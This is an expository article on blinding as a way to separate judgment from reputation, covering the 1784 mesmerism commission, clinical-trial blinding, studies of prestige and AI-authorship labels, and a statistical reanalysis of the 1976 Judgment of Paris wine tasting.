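# Blinding to separate judgment from reputation and source prestige

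## What does blinding hide, and how is its effect measured?

Blinding means withholding information about a work's source from the person who judges it. People use it where they suspect that a name will influence the judgment. Wine tasters pour from disguised bottles, orchestras audition players behind a screen, and many scientific journals remove authors' names from manuscripts before reviewers see them.

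Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells a trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in ninety-nine styles. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took thirty of these pieces in English translation, had the language model GPT-4 write its own version of each, and asked 556 people which of the two passages better fitted the intended style. Readers who saw only the letters A and B chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. Those who saw the true labels chose it 47.8% of the time, and those who saw the labels swapped, with Queneau's name on GPT-4's version, chose it 61.5% of the time. All three groups compared the same passages, so the 13.7-point difference between the true-label and swapped-label groups comes from the labels.

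A source cue is anything from which a judge can tell who made a work, such as a name, a label, an institution or a recognisable style. Hiding a name removes one cue but may leave the others. A prestige effect is the change in a judgment when someone attaches a respected or an obscure name to the same work. A label effect is the change when someone labels the same text as written by an AI or by a human. Queneau's readers may have shown both effects at once, because the human label also included a famous name. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with only the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they used AI models as the judges, so the figure for human readers still mixes the two effects.

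In peer review, where experts judge a manuscript before publication, single-blind review hides only the reviewers' names. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from the reviewers. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American publishing standard, replaces "blind" with "anonymized" to avoid an ableist term, and adds a triple form that also hides the names from the deciding editor. Medical researchers use the same vocabulary, loosely, for hiding which treatment a patient received. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on how to report clinical trials, cites a survey of 200 trials described as double-blind, in which researchers had blinded 18 different combinations of people.

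Ground truth is an independent, agreed standard for checking whether a judgment is correct. If a taster names the grape in a wine, the grower can confirm whether the taster is right. Calling the wine elegant reports perceived quality, which has no such standard.

### From mesmerism to the modern trial

In 1784 Louis XVI appointed a commission that included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier to examine the healing method that Anton Mesmer called animal magnetism. Mesmer taught that an invisible fluid runs through all bodies and that a practitioner can direct it to cure disease. His patients often fell into a "crisis" of convulsions or fainting. Mesmer would not let anyone inspect his methods, so the commissioners studied his follower Deslon.

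The commissioners faced two possible causes, the fluid and the patient's imagination, which always occurred together. *The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism* (Donaldson, 2014) includes a translation of Lavoisier's plan to separate them by secretly magnetising some people and falsely convincing people that a magnetiser was at work on them. At Franklin's house, a linen worker who wrongly believed she was being magnetised went into crisis within three minutes. The commissioners later sat her against a doorway covered with paper while a doctor magnetised her from the other side for half an hour. She chatted cheerfully and said she felt well. They also led a blindfolded boy of about twelve through an orchard where Deslon had magnetised one tree. He lost consciousness at the fourth tree he met, far from the magnetised one. Belief produced the whole effect even without magnetism, which did nothing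 on its own.

Kaptchuk (2011), in *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases*, traces blinding to exorcism rites of the late sixteenth century, before Franklin, whom the CONSORT guidance and others commonly credit with first using it in a scientific experiment. He shows that orthodox doctors adopted blinding to expose healers they already distrusted, and that the healers then used it to vindicate themselves. John Haygarth reported in 1800 that fake wooden "tractors" eased rheumatism about as well as the metal ones then fashionable for magnetic healing. In a test of homeopathy in Milwaukee in 1879–80, neither patients nor experimenters knew who had the remedy and who had a sugar pill.

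Doctors were slower to use blinding to test their own treatments. Between 1911 and 1914 Adolf Bingel treated 937 diphtheria patients with either antitoxin or ordinary horse serum, alternating from one patient to the next, and concealed who received which from the patients and all the other physicians involved. Pharmacologists brought the practice from Germany to the United States, but according to Kaptchuk it remained marginal in medical research until random assignment of patients became accepted in the second half of the twentieth century.

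To measure the effect of blinding in medicine, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled 47 studies in *The impact of blinding on trial results*. Most of these studies compare blinded trials with separate unblinded trials, which may differ in many other ways. Trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the outcomes allow a cleaner comparison. Across 83 such trials, the ratio of the two odds ratios was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92), where 1 would mean no difference and a lower number means that the unblinded assessors overstated the benefit. The evidence is weaker for blinding patients and carers, for which the adjusted ratio was 0.94, with an interval that includes 1. According to the CONSORT guidance, blinding matters most when an outcome involves some subjectivity, such as pain, and is unlikely to matter for counting deaths.

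### A score in four parts

A simple model makes it easier to see what blinding can and cannot repair. Write the score that a judge gives to a work as

score = quality + response to the source + personal scale + noise

Quality is a property of the work itself. The response to the source is how much the judge raises or lowers the score because of who made the work. The personal scale is the judge's usual strictness or generosity, which is the same for every work. Noise is everything else that affects the score, such as a passing mood or a quirk of taste about this one piece.

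Suppose a manuscript deserves a 6. The author's fame adds 1, a strict reviewer takes off 0.5, and luck adds 0.3, for a score of 6.8. Without the name, the score is 5.8. Blinding removes the effect of fame but leaves the effects of strictness and luck, so it can make a particular score less accurate. If the reviewer took off 1.3 instead, with the same luck, the manuscript would get the 6 it deserves with the name, because fame and luck would offset the strictness, but a 5 without it.

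The terms that blinding does not remove can be large. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted a model of this kind, without a source term, to review scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The variance was 1.28 for the quality of the paper, 0.24 for the reviewers' personal offsets, and 1.27 for each reviewer's subjective view of the particular paper. With the offsets removed, about half of the remaining variance is opinion that other reviewers did not share. Offsets were relatively larger in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), which applied the same model to people rating the quality of reviews. The ratio of offset variance to quality variance was about 0.45 for most kinds of rater and 0.78 for authors, compared with 0.19 for the NeurIPS paper scores.

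An organiser can reduce these errors in other ways, by adding more judges or by recalibrating the scores of harsh and lenient ones. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) cites several proposals for recalibration. Neither remedy removes a response to the source that all the judges share. If every reviewer adds a point for a famous laboratory, the average of ten reviews still includes that point, and a recalibration model with no term for the source will include it in the estimate of quality. Agreement among judges who can all see the name is therefore weak evidence that they are responding to the work.

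### Crossing the true source with the stated one

To measure how beliefs about a source affect judgments of a work, an experimenter has to change those beliefs while keeping the work the same. Many studies do this by showing judges human-made works and telling some of them that a machine made the works. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that this design can estimate the effect of the label but not the effect of the actual source, which never varies.

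The remedy is to vary both. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011) describes the balanced placebo design, which drug researchers have long used to do this. Half the participants get the drug and half get a placebo, and within each half the researchers tell some people the truth and others the opposite. This is Lavoisier's plan with all four combinations included. In a study of texts, the true author replaces the drug, and the stated author replaces what the participants are told about it. A further group sees no author label and serves as the blind condition.

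In this invented example, an experimenter randomly assigns readers to groups and averages each group's scores out of 10. With enough readers in each group, noise and differences in how people use the scale roughly even out, so the remaining differences between groups come from the text and the label.

| Who wrote the text | Readers told "human" | Readers told nothing | Readers told "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
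| Human | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| AI | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The AI texts score 0.6 higher than the human texts in every column. Because the label is the same within a column, this difference is the effect of the text. In either row, changing the label from human to AI lowers the score of the same text by 0.8, which is the label effect. Compared with the unlabelled scores in the middle column, the human label adds 0.2 and the AI label subtracts 0.6. An ordinary survey of readers would have only the scores for honestly labelled texts, which are 6.0 for human texts and 5.8 for AI texts. The human texts therefore appear slightly better, although readers who don't know the source prefer the AI texts by 0.6.

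Simple subtraction works here because the label lowers the scores of both kinds of text by the same amount. If the bottom right cell were 5.2, the label would lower the scores of AI texts by 1.4 but those of human texts by only 0.8, and the average of 1.1 would be wrong for both. Statisticians call this difference in effect an interaction. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* describes the same problem in medicine, where subtracting the placebo result misstates a drug's effect if the drug works differently in people who know they are taking it.

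Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used this design to test 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. The 641 participants rated the texts on a five-point scale. For overall quality, the human texts averaged 3.64 under a human label, 3.60 with no label and 3.52 under an AI label. The AI texts averaged 4.13, 4.08 and 3.91. Overall, the AI texts scored clearly higher than the human ones (4.02 against 3.58). The label effect was in the expected direction but small, and it did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Two choices limit the conclusions. The researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human-sounding, so the result applies to AI advice that passes for human. They also dropped 288 people who misremembered their instructions, which left 268 under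 the AI label and only 155 with no label.

The unlabelled group needs care in any case, because readers without a label can still guess who or what wrote a text. *Know Your Author* (2026) predicted that unlabelled short stories would score between those labelled as human and those labelled as AI. They scored lowest, at 4.37, against 4.72 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label, though the differences could have been due to chance. Labels on other items can also affect judgments. The EEG paper describes an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles in which naming an AI as the writer lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A blind group should therefore see no labels on any item and hear nothing about AI, as in Haverals and Martin's study.

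Participants may also doubt false labels, and Enck and colleagues single out medical students as a sceptical audience. Using false labels also requires the experimenter to lie. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* counts deception in two of the four arms of the balanced design. Such deception is easier to justify with healthy volunteers reading short stories than with patients in pain.

### Fairness, accuracy and trust

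People who call for blinding may want any of three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

Fairness to candidates means treating equal work equally, whoever made it. The crossed experiment tests this directly. If the same manuscript scores higher under a famous name, the procedure treats authors unequally. Researchers can show this without knowing how good the manuscript is.

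Blinding can make a review fairer but less accurate, meaning that the verdict is further from the right one. A reviewer who has no time to check a long calculation may judge it more accurately if they know that its author rarely makes mistakes. Hiding the name puts an unknown author on equal terms, but it also removes this clue. The clue is useful at least to a reader who has not followed the argument well enough for it to screen off its source, that is, for the name to add no further information.

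Public trust depends on whether outsiders accept the procedure. When Mesmer proposed a trial of his method in 1780, he asked that the government's witnesses come from outside medicine, so that nobody could suspect them of taking sides. The commission of 1784 blindfolded its subjects but was willing to let prestige influence its readers. A summary of its report in Donaldson's collection lists Franklin's celebrated name among the things that would inspire confidence. Distrust does not always lead to calls for more blinding. According to NISO (2023), concerns about fairness in peer review have produced demands for greater transparency. A blind procedure might win trust without changing any verdicts, or it might improve verdicts and still be distrusted by outsiders.

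Accuracy is the hardest of the three to test. The commissioners of 1784 could test it because they knew which tree Deslon had magnetised, so a boy who collapsed at another tree was wrong. Judges of manuscripts or prose have no known answer to check their judgments against. *PeerReview4All* (2018), which proposes a way of assigning reviewers to papers, includes a model in which each paper has a "true, unknown quality" around which the scores scatter. The model treats that quality as an ordinary variable, but in practice the scores are the only evidence of it.

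The crossed table does not solve this problem. In the invented example, the AI text earns 6.6, 6.4 or 5.8 depending on the label. The experiment shows how much the label changes the score, but not which score is correct. Treating the unlabelled 6.4 as the true value assumes that the source should count for nothing, but people who defend looking at the name dispute that. Later success, such as a paper's citations, is a common substitute for ground truth, but it comes largely from readers who could see who wrote the paper. Another substitute, a second blind panel, avoids that problem, but its agreement with the first shows only that the procedure is consistent, since two panels with the same bad taste would also agree.

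## How much does a name change what people think of the same words?

Psychologists began testing this in the 1930s by putting false names on real texts. They called the influence of a respected name "prestige suggestion", an older term for the prestige effect.

### The first experiments

Muzafer Sherif began his experiments at Harvard in 1931 and described them in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935). He asked students to rank sixteen well-known writers, among them Dickens, Poe and Tolstoy, by how much they liked each writer's work. A month later he asked the same students to rank sixteen passages of three or four lines, each with one of the writers' names under it. Robert Louis Stevenson had written all the passages, and three judges had thought them about equal in literary value.

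For each student, Sherif calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the passages were in the same order as the authors, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The average was 0.45 for the 25 Harvard students who made no special effort to ignore the names, and 0.53 for 11 such students at Radcliffe, the neighbouring women's college. Among students who tried to ignore the names, the average was −0.30 for eight at Harvard and 0.04 for eight at Radcliffe.

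Sherif repeated the experiment in Ankara with 106 students and twelve Turkish authors. This time he used two versions that paired the names with different passages, in case the popular names had been on better passages. The correlations were 0.46 for men and 0.50 for women. A third experiment, with 70 people in the United States, found average correlations between 0.30 and 0.45 among those who did not ignore the names.

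These averages overstate the effect on readers as a whole, because Sherif left out or counted separately the people who ignored the names. Including all 33 Harvard students in the first experiment lowers the average correlation to about 0.27. The low figures for the students who resisted the names don't prove that trying to ignore them works, since the students chose whether to try. The effect also depended on what a reader currently thought of an author. One student had ranked Mark Twain second among the writers but put the passage with his name last, explaining that a recent critical study of Twain's writings had prejudiced the student against him.

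Lorge and Curtiss studied political opinions in *Prestige, Suggestion, and Attitudes* (1936). Participants rated their agreement with 50 quotations on a five-point scale. Each quotation appeared with the names of two public figures, and participants had to pick the true author. About a month later, they rated the quotations again with only the true author's name shown. They had also rated how much they respected each figure's political opinions, and they tended to agree more with a statement when they connected it with someone they respected more. One quotation was Thomas Jefferson's remark that a little rebellion now and then is a good thing, with Lenin offered as the other possible author. Lorge concluded that prestige must have changed people's evaluation of the statement regardless of its content, since the statement itself had stayed the same.

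### Asch's objection

Solomon Asch, later famous for his conformity experiments, rejected this conclusion in *The Doctrine of Suggestion, Prestige, and Imitation in Social Psychology* (1948). He accepted that ratings changed with the author, but argued that the statement's meaning could change too, because people understand a remark partly through what they know about the speaker. "A little rebellion" suggests lively political protest when attributed to Jefferson and violent revolution when attributed to Lenin. Someone who approves of protest but disapproves of revolution can therefore agree with Jefferson and disagree with Lenin without contradiction, and without copying anyone. Lorge's assumption that a logical reader would give both the same rating holds only if both mean the same thing.

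Asch asked students to write down what various statements meant to them. One passage announced that the old capitalism of low wages and resistance to collective bargaining was gone forever. Students who thought the union leader Harry Bridges had written it read it as an account of what labour had won and a promise to defend those gains, while those who saw the name of Eric Johnston, president of the US Chamber of Commerce, read it as a policy for enlightened business. Asch drew on the work of Helen Block Lewis, whose 1941 study of prestige suggestion had already challenged the idea of blind copying. In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) describes another of Asch's experiments, in which students who heard that their peers approved of "politicians" thought of statesmen such as Franklin Roosevelt, and students who heard that their peers disapproved thought of corrupt officials.

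Asch had a different explanation for Sherif's results. Sixteen short passages by the same writer are hard to rank by quality, but the student still has to rank them and may worry about looking foolish. The name attached to each passage is the only obvious clue. Sherif's instructions told students to guess if they found the passages hard to distinguish. On Asch's view, the correlations show how people break ties when they have to produce an answer, and we may not learn much from them about how people read Dickens or Poe at home.

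The objection also complicates the crossed experiment described earlier, which keeps the words constant but may not keep their meaning constant. If Asch is right, a name can change the meaning that the reader is scoring, as well as raise or lower the score. Blinding does not solve this problem, because a reader who sees the remark about rebellion without a name still has to decide what sort of rebellion the author meant.

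Students' written interpretations are not enough to decide between Asch and Lorge, because a reader who dislikes Lenin might reject the statement first and then find a meaning that justifies rejecting it. A better test would be to show new readers the interpretations written under each name, with the names removed. If meaning explains the effect, the new readers should prefer the "Jefferson" interpretations by about as much as the original readers preferred Jefferson's version. An experimenter could also add a sentence to specify that the rebellion is peaceful. Jefferson's advantage should then mostly disappear if it came from the meaning, but remain if people follow names they respect.

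Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare plan, varying the plan's generosity and which party supported it. In the first experiment, with 72 students in the analysis, liberals rated their support at 5.46 on a seven-point scale when Democrats backed the plan and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated theirs at 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Neither group preferred the plan that matched its ideology, although one version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and the other $250. In the fourth experiment, Cohen found that party support changed what students assumed about the facts of the policy and which moral values they connected with it, and that these changes produced the effect on their attitudes.

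This supports Asch, though not conclusively. The newspaper reports also quoted politicians, whose arguments differed depending on which party supported the plan, so the students had more to go on than a party name. They may also have adopted their party's position first and then adjusted their view of the plan. But it is hard to explain by copying alone why students as a whole preferred the generous version to the harsh one, by 4.94 to 3.70, when Republicans backed the plan. People who merely followed their party would have rated the two versions alike.

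The students had little idea how much the parties had influenced them. When asked how much different factors had contributed to their opinion, they rated the details of the proposal 5.71 out of 7 and the views of a typical Democrat or Republican only 3.25. A judge's assurance that a name made no difference is therefore poor evidence.

### What happens when the source fades from mind

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students whole articles and asked for their opinions on the topics in questions that didn't mention the source. The articles discussed whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article came in two versions with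 opposite conclusions, and either version could carry a trusted or a distrusted name. The submarine article carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% considered trustworthy.

The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Hovland and Weiss counted how often opinions moved towards the article's conclusion and subtracted how often they moved away from it. Immediately after reading, the net change was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students had learned the facts about equally well from both, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers out of four.

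Four weeks later, the difference in opinions had disappeared. The net change since before the reading had fallen to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen to 14.0% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss called the rise a "sleeper effect" and explained it by separating learning an argument from accepting it. A student who read *Pravda* learned the argument but resisted it because of its source. Over the following weeks, the student came to think of the argument without thinking of *Pravda*, and the resistance weakened. The student didn't have to forget the source altogether. After four weeks, more than half of the students in every group they compared could still name it when asked.

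This result fits poorly with Asch's explanation. If *Pravda*'s name had changed what the article meant to readers, they might have remembered that meaning, and the difference in opinion should then have lasted longer. It seems more likely that readers understood the article in much the same way under either name but gave it less weight when it was attributed to *Pravda*. But a factual article about submarines leaves less room for reinterpretation than a sentence about rebellion, and a quiz on its facts does not test how readers understood its purpose.

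Students' views of the articles also depended on their prior opinions. Among those who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought its conclusion was justified when it came from a trusted source and 51.2% when it came from a distrusted one. Among the rest, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. Hovland and Weiss compare the highest and lowest of these figures in their summary, but that 35-point gap combines the effects of source and prior opinion. With prior opinion held constant, the source accounts for 13 to 21 points. No group read the articles without a named source, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from trust raising the ratings and how much from distrust lowering them.

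### Famous names and party names

More recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a name matters at all. Acerbi and Tehrani (2018), in *Did Einstein Really Say that?*, showed 161 participants pairs of quotations on the same topic, randomly assigning a famous name to one and an invented name to the other, and asked which was more inspirational. Famous names gave no significant advantage, even when quotations about science and literature carried the names of famous scientists and writers. Quotations that people had chosen more often when they saw them without names were also more likely to be chosen with names attached.

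In a further experiment, 190 people rated the same six quotations, each under either a famous or an unknown name. The famous names received somewhat higher ratings, but again the differences were not significant, though the experiment may have missed a small effect. Telling people that many others had chosen a quotation did increase its appeal, but its content had a larger effect. Acerbi and Tehrani suggest that people did not need a famous person's guidance because judging a quotation takes no expertise.

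Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2018) found the opposite with equally harmless sayings in *The source attribution effect*. In four studies with 2,182 people, they varied religious and political sources. German atheists agreed less with widely acceptable Bible verses when they knew the source (4.47 on a seven-point scale, against 4.85 without a source). Christians agreed more (5.74 against 5.36). When the researchers passed off sayings by Greek philosophers as Bible verses, Christians' agreement rose from 3.90 to 4.41, but atheists' hardly changed.

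In the week before the 2016 US election, Democrats and Republicans agreed more with quotations attributed to a politician from their own party, whether or not that politician had said them. In Britain, researchers attributed statements such as "It is better to be loyal to our friends" to the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn or the Conservative prime minister Theresa May. Labour supporters agreed more with statements under Corbyn's name than with statements under no name, and Conservatives agreed less. May's name had no such effect.

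Hanel and colleagues also estimated how much the ratings of opposing groups overlapped, where 100% means identical distributions.

| Groups | Overlap with no source | Overlap with a source |
|---|---|---|
| Atheists and Christians | 71% | 47% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 83% | 55% |
| Labour and Conservative supporters | 94% | 84% |

The names moved the British groups' opinions apart, but each group still agreed with every statement on average, whoever's name was on it. Giving people more time to think did not reduce the effect in either of the two studies that tried it.

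The simplest explanation for the different results is that fame and allegiance affect judgment differently. Acerbi and Tehrani checked that people recognised the famous names, but not whether they respected them or felt any loyalty to them. They also removed controversial political figures, including Lenin, from the list. Sherif compared each student's ranking of the passages with their ranking of the authors, so he could detect a personal liking for Poe or Tolstoy that an average over famous names would miss. His passages were also nearly equal in quality, so the names could have more influence on the rankings.

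Cohen proposes that a group's opinion has the most influence when the thing being judged is open to interpretation and the group is relevant to it. Hanel and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Wyer that supports the second condition. American partisans followed their own party's arguments about euthanasia, but the party mattered much less, or not at all, for arguments about university course requirements. A scientist's fame has little to do with a saying about friendship, but, as Asch would expect, a party leader's name can turn a vague line about safety into a hint about policing or immigration.

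Moral judgments can change a great deal with the name. Hanel and colleagues describe a 1966 study by Tamarin in which 1,000 Jewish pupils read the biblical account of Joshua conquering a city and killing everyone in it. Sixty percent approved of his actions. When the same story was about a General Lin in ancient China, 7% approved. The pupils may have been loyal to Joshua, but they may also have known that in the Bible he acts on God's command, which the story of General Lin leaves out. The 53-point difference could come from either or both.

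For *The effect of source credibility on the evaluation of statements*, van der Miesen, van der Lande and colleagues (2022) wrote profound-sounding but meaningless statements that could plausibly have come from either a spiritual or a scientific authority. Such statements leave the source as much room as possible to shape the interpretation, so the study cannot show how much a name matters when the words have a clear meaning. It also does not repeat either of the 2018 experiments. To test the allegiance explanation directly, researchers would need to give the same groups of readers the same quotations, attributed to people who are equally famous but on different sides.

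## What did the 1976 Judgment of Paris wine tasting show?

On 24 May 1976, nine French wine experts met in Paris to taste wines from France and California without seeing the labels. The organisers announced Californian wines as the winners among both the whites and the reds. Steven Spurrier, an English merchant with a wine shop and school in the city, ran the event with Patricia Gallagher, the school's American director. *Time* magazine called it "The Judgment of Paris", and many people in the wine trade credit it with making California's reputation.

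Spurrier and Gallagher wanted to show French experts what California could do, and had not originally planned a blind tasting. In *The Judgment of Paris* (2016), Spurrier recalled realising only a week or so beforehand that eight of the nine judges had probably never tasted a Californian wine. He explains in the Académie du Vin Library's *The Judgement of Paris, The Historic 1976 Tasting that Revolutionized Wine* that he feared they would give the wines only faint praise if they knew what they were drinking. He therefore took four white Burgundies and four red Bordeaux of the highest reputation from his shop and had the judges taste them and the Californian wines blind.

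The judges tasted ten whites and then ten reds, with six Californian and four French wines in each round. Spurrier had drawn the pouring order from a hat the day before. Each of the nine judges marked each wine out of 20, so a wine could score at most 180. Spurrier and Gallagher also marked the wines, but did not count their own scores. De Nicoló (2024) reports in *Wine ratings and commercial reality* that the judges divided their points between appearance, nose, mouth and harmony, but that only the overall marks have become public.

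### What the judges could guess

Spurrier announced the results for the white wines while waiters were pouring the reds, so the judges knew they had put a Californian Chardonnay first before they tasted the reds. He had the impression that they meant to be more protective of France in the second round. Many gave some Californian reds single-digit marks, which he considered rare for fine wines.

The judges also discussed the wines before marking them, so their marks were not nine independent opinions. *The Judgment at 50* (Frank, 2026) reports that Spurrier had told them to expect only Californian wines and mentioned the French ones just before they started, which set them debating where each wine came from. Their guesses could be badly wrong. Claude Dubois-Millot, of the Gault-Millau restaurant guide, declared that one white was obviously Californian because it had no smell, but it was a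 Bâtard-Montrachet, from one of the most prized vineyards in Burgundy.

Wrong guesses matter because judges can respond to a source they only imagine, as readers of unlabelled stories may do. Spurrier told Smithsonian Magazine he thought the top red, a 1973 Cabernet Sauvignon from Stag's Leap Wine Cellars, won because the judges took it for a Bordeaux. If he was right, the prestige of Bordeaux helped a Californian wine beat the Bordeaux wines in the tasting. Nobody recorded each judge's guesses next to the marks, so we cannot check his explanation.

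The choice of wines also limits what the tasting showed. Spurrier picked the Californian wines himself, from small estates, and each round had six of them against four French wines. If all ten wines in a round had been equally good and luck had decided the order, a Californian wine would have come first 60% of the time, and California would have won both rounds 36% of the time.

### One and a half points

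Stag's Leap won the red round with 127.5 points. Château Mouton-Rothschild 1970 had 126, Château Haut-Brion 1970 had 125.5 and Château Montrose 1970 had 122. Christian Vannequé, head sommelier of the restaurant La Tour d'Argent, gave Stag's Leap 16.5. If he had given it 15, it would have tied with Mouton.

The judges disagreed too widely for the lead to mean much. Three judges marked Mouton and Stag's Leap two points apart, and two gave both wines the same mark. Michel Dovaz, a teacher at Spurrier's school, gave Mouton 15 and Stag's Leap 10. Odette Kahn, editor of *La Revue du vin de France*, gave Stag's Leap 15 and Mouton 12. Frank reports that she later unsuccessfully demanded her scorecard back. Across the nine judges, the lead of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 7, so a similar panel could easily have reversed it.

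Adding marks also gives more influence to judges who spread their marks widely. Kahn's marks for the reds ran from 2 to 15, while those of Pierre Tari, who owned a Bordeaux château, ran from 11 to 17. A judge who is equally harsh on all ten wines doesn't change their order. Ashenfelter and Quandt's *Analyzing a wine tasting statistically* (2018, first published in the 1990s) converts each judge's marks into ranks from first to tenth and adds up the ranks, so that every judge has the same influence.

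Ranks have a drawback too, because they discard the size of the gaps between scores. Vannequé gave Mouton 16, Ridge Monte Bello (a Californian Cabernet) 15.5 and Montrose 11. In ranks these wines are fourth, fifth and sixth, so the half-point gap counts as much as the gap of four and a half points. The statistician Domenic Cicchetti defended the original scores in 2004, arguing that converting them to ranks produces invalid results. De Nicoló describes a 2006 article in which Cicchetti studied how far the judges agreed and pointed out that splitting the panel by the judges' consistency could change the outcome.

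Neither side can settle this from the marks alone, because they don't show why Kahn gave a wine a 2. She may have found it nearly undrinkable, in which case ranks discard useful information, or she may have liked to use the whole scale, in which case ranks remove a distortion.

### Nine judges or eleven

*Contre-degustation Olympiades du Vin According to Borda* (Hulkower, 2021) explains another way of combining judges' rankings, the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With ten wines, a judge's favourite gets 9 points, the next gets 8, and so on down to 0 for the last. Tied wines each get the average of the points for the places they occupy. This is equivalent to adding ranks, except that the highest total wins instead of the lowest. When Hulkower applied the Borda count to the Paris reds in 2009, Haut-Brion won.

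Yet Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero (2020), in *Wine Ratings*, report that adding ranks, as Ashenfelter and Quandt suggested, produces a tie between Stag's Leap and Montrose. Both methods use the same information, so they should agree. Probably one calculation used only the nine official judges and the other also included Spurrier and Gallagher. De Nicoló complains that most studies have wrongly counted all eleven. Hulkower quotes Spurrier as writing in 1996 that he had divided the totals by eleven, but in later accounts Spurrier said nine.

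Recomputing the ranks from the score table reproduces both published results. In the table below, tied wines share the average rank, and a lower rank sum is better.

| Wine | Points, nine judges | Rank sum, nine judges | Points, eleven judges | Rank sum, eleven judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's Leap | 127.5 | 32.5 | 155.5 | 41 |
| Mouton-Rothschild | 126 | 37 | 155 | 43 |
| Haut-Brion | 125.5 | 30 | 145.5 | 49 |
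| Montrose | 122 | 32.5 | 150 | 41 |

Haut-Brion wins on ranks when nine judges are counted, and Stag's Leap ties for second with Montrose. Adding the two organisers, Gallagher and Spurrier, drops Haut-Brion to fourth, because Gallagher placed it ninth and Spurrier placed it last. Stag's Leap leads on points either way, but its lead over Mouton shrinks to half a point with eleven judges. The nine-judge count is the right one for the official result because the organisers had decided to leave out their own marks.

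Copies of the score table differ by a point or two for some of the lower wines, but this does not change the order of these four. Published lists also disagree about which of Montrose and Haut-Brion had 125.5 points and which had 122. Spurrier remembers giving his top mark jointly to Montrose, Mouton, Ridge and Stag's Leap. Of the two disputed columns of scores, only the one totalling 122 fits that memory, which makes it Montrose's. The Académie du Vin Library lists the two averages the other way round. If it is right, Montrose wins on ranks instead of Haut-Brion, and the winner is still French.

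Gergaud and colleagues tried further rules for ranking the wines. One counts how many judges gave a wine at least a chosen pass mark. With all eleven judges and a pass mark of 10, Stag's Leap, Mouton and Montrose tie for first. With a pass mark of 15, Mouton comes first if every pass counts as one point, but Stag's Leap comes first if each judge has one point to divide equally among the wines he or she passed.

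De Nicoló asks whether the differences between the wines' scores are large enough to be meaningful. He first rescales each judge's marks so that all the judges have the same average and spread, which removes Kahn's extra influence while keeping the relative size of her preferences. On this scale, the top four reds run from 13.98 for Stag's Leap down to 13.81, a gap of 0.17. Two wines have to differ by about 2.63 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

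De Nicoló then sorts the wines into classes by dividing each score by 2.63 and dropping the fraction. Stag's Leap and the three leading Bordeaux are in the top class, Ridge and Château Léoville Las Cases are in the second, and the remaining four Californian wines are in the third. Two wines in the same class always differ by less than 2.63, which is too little to separate them statistically, but wines in different classes can also be that close. Ridge scored 12.21, only 1.77 below Stag's Leap, but ended up in a lower class because a boundary lay between them. De Nicoló accepts this because shops and competitions need classes that do not overlap. A stricter test, which allows for the 45 possible comparisons among ten wines, moves Ridge into the top class.

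For the white wines, the announced totals were 132 for Chateau Montelena, from California, and 126.5 for a Meursault-Charmes, from Burgundy. But the nine judges' individual marks add up to 130.5 for each wine, so there seems to have been an addition error. The judges' rankings support the Californian win more strongly. One judge, Dovaz, gave Montelena only 3 out of 20, but a single very low mark matters less when the wines are ranked, and Montelena wins on ranks by 23.5 to 26, where lower is better. All nine judges put a Californian white first, with six choosing Montelena and three choosing Chalone Vineyard.

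### How well do judges agree with themselves?

Judges can disagree about a wine without being unreliable. Vannequé gave Clos du Val, a Californian red, 16.5 points, while de Villaine gave it 5 and Kahn gave it 2, but all three may have reported their own tastes faithfully. To find out whether a judge is consistent, an organiser has to serve the same wine again without telling the judge.

Robert Hodgson tested how consistently judges scored the same wine at the California State Fair wine competition. Between 2005 and 2008, judges received flights of about 30 wines that included three glasses from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their marks for the three glasses within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. The Paris judges tasted each wine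 once, so nobody knows how much their marks would have changed on a second tasting. But Hodgson's results make it hard to take seriously a lead of 1.5 points out of a possible 180.

Some drinkers struggle even to tell two wines apart. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes tests by Roman Weil in which tasters received three glasses, two of them containing the same wine, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Tasters succeeded 41% of the time when the wines came from a good and a bad vintage, and 40% when they were a producer's reserve and regular bottlings. Those who did tell the wines apart were about as likely to prefer the supposedly worse one as the better one, although the prices differed roughly tenfold.

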